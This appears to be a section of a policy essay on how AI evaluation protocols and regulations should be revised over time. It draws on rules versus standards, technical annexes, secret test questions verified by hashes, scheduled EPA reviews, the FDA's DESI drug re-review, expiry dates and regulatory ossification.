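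### General duties and technical annexes

Legislators can avoid some revisions by writing less detailed laws. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the costs of doing so. Kaplow calls a law a "rule" if its content is settled before people act, like a speed limit of 30 miles per hour. The content of a "standard", in this narrower legal sense, is settled afterwards, as when a judge decides whether somebody drove carefully. Rules usually cost more to write, while standards cost more to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

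A requirement to test with 50 million tokens is a rule in Kaplow's sense, and the EU code's demand for "state-of-the-art" tests is a standard. Which is cheaper depends partly on how many people will use the detail before it goes out of date. Suppose an exact protocol costs £600,000 to write and saves each user £50,000 in technical and legal advice. It saves money overall if more than 12 users rely on it, but if officials have to rewrite it every year, it needs that many users each year. A detailed protocol might not be worth the expense if it is written just for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but it probably would be if thousands of hospitals could use it when buying AI systems.

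A common compromise is to put a stable principle in the main text and the technical detail in an annex that officials can change more easily. The car safety agency, for example, keeps its injury limits separate from its descriptions of crash-test dummies. Companies benefit most, because they can plan for years around the principle and leave the annex to their engineers.

But a new annex can change how strict the principle is, because more models may cross the same threshold when given a larger token budget. No legislator would have voted on that change, and the Pennsylvania court had a similar concern about the medical guide.

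A legislature could reduce the problem by requiring officials to try each new annex on a few reference models. If the results changed by more than a set amount, officials would have to adjust the threshold to compensate or go through a fuller procedure to make the law stricter.

### Overlapping versions, parallel tests and secret questions

Numbered versions with an overlap period also suit companies, which can finish work under the old version while preparing for the new one, and they give judges a dated text to apply. But the overlap needs an end date. American car makers could choose between two crash-test dummies for 11 years, and nuclear inspection rules from 1968 still apply in India, Israel and Pakistan.

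A choice of versions also makes a test easier to pass. Suppose a borderline model has a 50% chance of passing each of two versions, and the results are independent. A developer that can try both and report the better result has a 75% chance of passing. The institute should make developers choose a version before testing starts.

If the institute runs the old and new tests side by side on the same models, the results are more useful to a government that wants to follow a trend. Courts can use them too. If a developer tested a model in March and the test changed in June, an expert could estimate what the March score would have been under the June version.

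Parallel tests fail when they rank the models differently. If model A scores 40 and model B scores 60 on the old test, but A scores 70 and B scores 50 on the new one, no formula can convert the old scores to the new ones while keeping the models in the same order. When the results differ this much, the tests are probably measuring different abilities. The institute should then end the old series and start a new one, even though ministers will dislike losing their trend line.

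An institute can publish its test method but keep the questions secret. This prevents some gaming and lets the institute replace leaked questions without changing the published text. Governments and buyers can trust the score more, as long as they trust the tester.

Courts and foreign institutes may find such a score harder to use, because they can't check whether a question was faulty or whether the tester swapped in easier ones. The institute could publish a cryptographic hash of the question set before each test. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and it changes if anybody alters the file. In a dispute, an expert could examine the questions privately and confirm that they match the hash. The institute could publish the questions once it retired them. The questions still become less secret with use, because they pass through the developer's computers whenever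 the testers use a model the developer hosts.

### Reviews that agencies promise

Many agencies have promised to review their rules on a schedule, but few seem to have done it. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 American initiatives for reviewing existing rules. Only five had both committed in advance to reconsider a policy and gathered new evidence for the purpose. These five covered air pollution, aircraft safety, drug safety, human nutrition and animal nutrition.

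Six other initiatives had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers couldn't confirm that any had happened. The car safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used a study to adjust a rule. McCray and colleagues found their cases partly by asking lawyers and officials, so five in 32 isn't a reliable rate for the whole government, though agencies have little reason to hide a successful programme.

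The best example is the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) work on air pollution. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its limits for six common pollutants every five years. Research staff summarise the new science, outside specialists check the summary, and policy officials then consider whether to recommend a change. The reviews have run late, and several began only after opponents sued. But by 2010 the EPA had reviewed the limits for all six pollutants, tightening some and relaxing others.

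The reviews changed which airborne particles the EPA measured. The early limits covered all suspended particles. Studies then linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness, so the agency moved to particles below 10 micrometres and later added limits for those below 2.5. Congress also increased funding for particle research, with a ten-year programme aimed at the coming reviews. Researchers have more reason to study a question when they know officials will reopen it.

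A review date helps companies plan and gives campaigners a fixed occasion to present evidence, but it does little good if nobody can enforce it or pay for the review. Independent scientists used to update American nutrition guidelines about every five years, but core funding ended in 1995 and reviews now happen only when somebody raises the money. McCray and colleagues also suggest why so few groups demand regular reviews. Agencies fear looking indecisive and would rather spend small budgets on new rules. Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans, and campaign groups may expect companies to outspend them at each review.

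Agencies often change their rules, but mostly without a schedule. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues traced 183 rules from the EPA, OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The agencies had revised 73% of them at least once, making 462 revisions in all. The EPA had revised nearly 90% of its rules, and the other two agencies a little over half. Formal reviews ordered by Congress or the president led to fewer than 1% of the revisions. Most followed from the agency's own experience, requests from affected groups or court decisions.

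The finding for OSHA seems to contradict the history of its chemical limits because the study began with rules from the mid-1970s, which left out limits that OSHA adopted in 1971 and never revised. OSHA seems to have kept revising the rules it wrote itself while leaving most of the borrowed limits alone.

The EPA's rules for testing chemicals are the closest match to an AI evaluation protocol, because they tell manufacturers how to run a test. The EPA revised all 21 of the testing rules in the study. Nearly three-quarters of the revisions recorded agreements it had already reached with manufacturers. In one revision, it approved a single six-hour exposure, with three sampling times, for a test of two chemicals on mice. It usually published only the changed words, without explaining what they meant for the test.

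This is an efficient way to fix a protocol, and an AI institute will need something like it. But outsiders can't tell whether such a change corrects a mistake or makes the test easier. Only a third of the revisions in the study went through formal public comment. In one "correction", OSHA changed "should" to "shall" in a rule on concrete construction, which apparently turned advice into a legal duty. The EPA changed one chemical test five times in six years without public comment. Each step looked minor, but Wagner and colleagues judged the combined effect significant. An institute that revises its protocols by agreement with developers should publish its reasons and compare the current version with both the previous one and the original.

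Scheduled revisions can also come too late when there is a sudden jump in what models can do. Wansley's *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* proposes that an agency commit in advance to adopting a stricter rule once a private party credibly shows that a stated condition has been met. An AI institute could similarly promise to replace a test as soon as any two models solve 90% of it. This approach depends on somebody producing the evidence. A developer has little reason to prove that its own test has become too easy, so the institute would need to check the condition itself or let outside researchers do so.

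### A new test for drugs already on sale

The largest American attempt to apply a new test to old products began in 1962. A 1938 law had required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe. Congress now also required them to show that it worked, and applied this requirement to drugs approved under the old law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had let 9,457 applications take effect since 1938, and about 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973). Manufacturers were also selling thousands of similar products they had never submitted to the FDA.

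Congress gave companies two years to collect evidence. The FDA didn't begin a full review until 1966, when it hired the National Academy of Sciences to set up expert panels. Between October 1967 and April 1969 the panels delivered 2,824 reports on about 3,700 drugs from 237 companies. The FDA then published its own rating of each drug. A company with a "probably effective" drug got 12 months to find better evidence, and one with a "possibly effective" drug got six. Both could keep selling their drugs in the meantime.

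In February 1972, more than seven years after the two-year grace period ended, the FDA still had 814 reports to evaluate. The American Public Health Association had sued, and a federal district court ruled against the agency in *American Public Health Association v. Veneman* (1972). The judge found that the FDA had extended the grace period far beyond what Congress intended, and that the court should set a deadline for the rest of the work. The FDA had left some drugs on sale even though their makers hadn't asked for a hearing.

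The Supreme Court strengthened the FDA's position the following year. It read the law's grandfather clause as covering only drugs that had never been subject to the approval system, so drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were not exempt. The Court also let the FDA refuse a hearing to a company whose evidence plainly failed to meet the published criteria. Without that power, companies with no proper studies could have delayed the review for years by demanding hearings. Hynson, the company in the case, did win a hearing for its drug Lutrexin.

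The review was well worth doing. Karst (2016), in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, reproduces figures that the FDA gave Congress. The review covered about 3,400 drugs with more than 16,000 claimed uses. By 1984 the agency had found about 2,225 of the drugs effective for at least one use. The rest, roughly a third, had failed or were still in dispute. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* records a final decision as late as April 2022, 60 years after the law passed, and still lists six open cases.

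The FDA lets a drug stay on sale while its case is open, so a company with weak evidence gains from every delay. An expiry date reverses that incentive, because the company loses its approval on a fixed day unless it supplies new evidence. Patients and buyers benefit because they aren't left relying on an old approval indefinitely.

Expiry dates can do harm too. A useful drug might disappear because it is too cheap for anyone to pay for new studies, or because the agency is slow to read them. Officials who foresee this will want to extend the date, and companies that expect an extension won't hurry. For example, Congress set a deadline for modern warning systems in aircraft, then exempted Boeing's pending models two days after the deadline passed.

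AI tests are better suited to expiry than drug approvals because they are easier to repeat. A clinical trial can take years, while the British institute can repeat an attack on its hardest range for a few hundred dollars. The institutes issue no approvals, but they could put an end date on each report, so that after six months, say, a hospital or ministry would know to ask for a new result. A court could still use the expired report as evidence of what the developer knew when it released the model.

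### Rules that are hard to change

Most lawyers treat "ossification", the slowing of rule-making by procedure, as a fault, but Nielson (2018) argues in *Sticky Regulations* that it also has a benefit. Regulators often depend on private investment to reach their goals, and companies invest more when they expect a rule to last. An agency that can't change its rules quickly may therefore get more investment from the companies it regulates.

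Suppose a developer could spend £30 million on a secure testing centre that would save it £5 million a year under the current rules. The centre would pay for itself after six years. If the developer expects the next government to drop the rules after four, it would expect to lose £10 million and won't build it. A slow repeal procedure might change that decision without costing the public anything. *Optimal Ossification*, a later article by Nielson, adds that delay gives the public time to respond to important rules, and that people can lose confidence in law that changes too quickly.

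The EU's postponement of its high-risk duties supports Nielson's argument, because the companies that had trusted the original date gained little from preparing for it. The argument's main weakness is that a stable standard can be too lax to encourage investment in safety. OSHA's workplace limit for n-hexane has lasted since 1971, but it is so lax that it encourages hardly any. Slow procedures also prolong the absence of a rule, since they delay the first version as well as later ones. Wagner and colleagues found many small revisions, which suggests that the details of rules are less stable than the procedures imply.

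Nielson's argument is strongest for requirements that lead companies to build or hire for the long term, such as secure facilities and permanent safety teams. It is weak for test tasks, because no company should make a ten-year investment in passing a particular set of tasks.

Unlike OSHA, AI institutes can replace a protocol or withdraw a draft almost at will, so a promise to keep one stable isn't very credible by itself. An institute could make it more credible by putting a notice period in its access agreement with a developer and agreeing to pay for repeat tests if it changes the protocol early. It could still respond to an urgent danger, but it would have a reason not to revise the protocol for small improvements.
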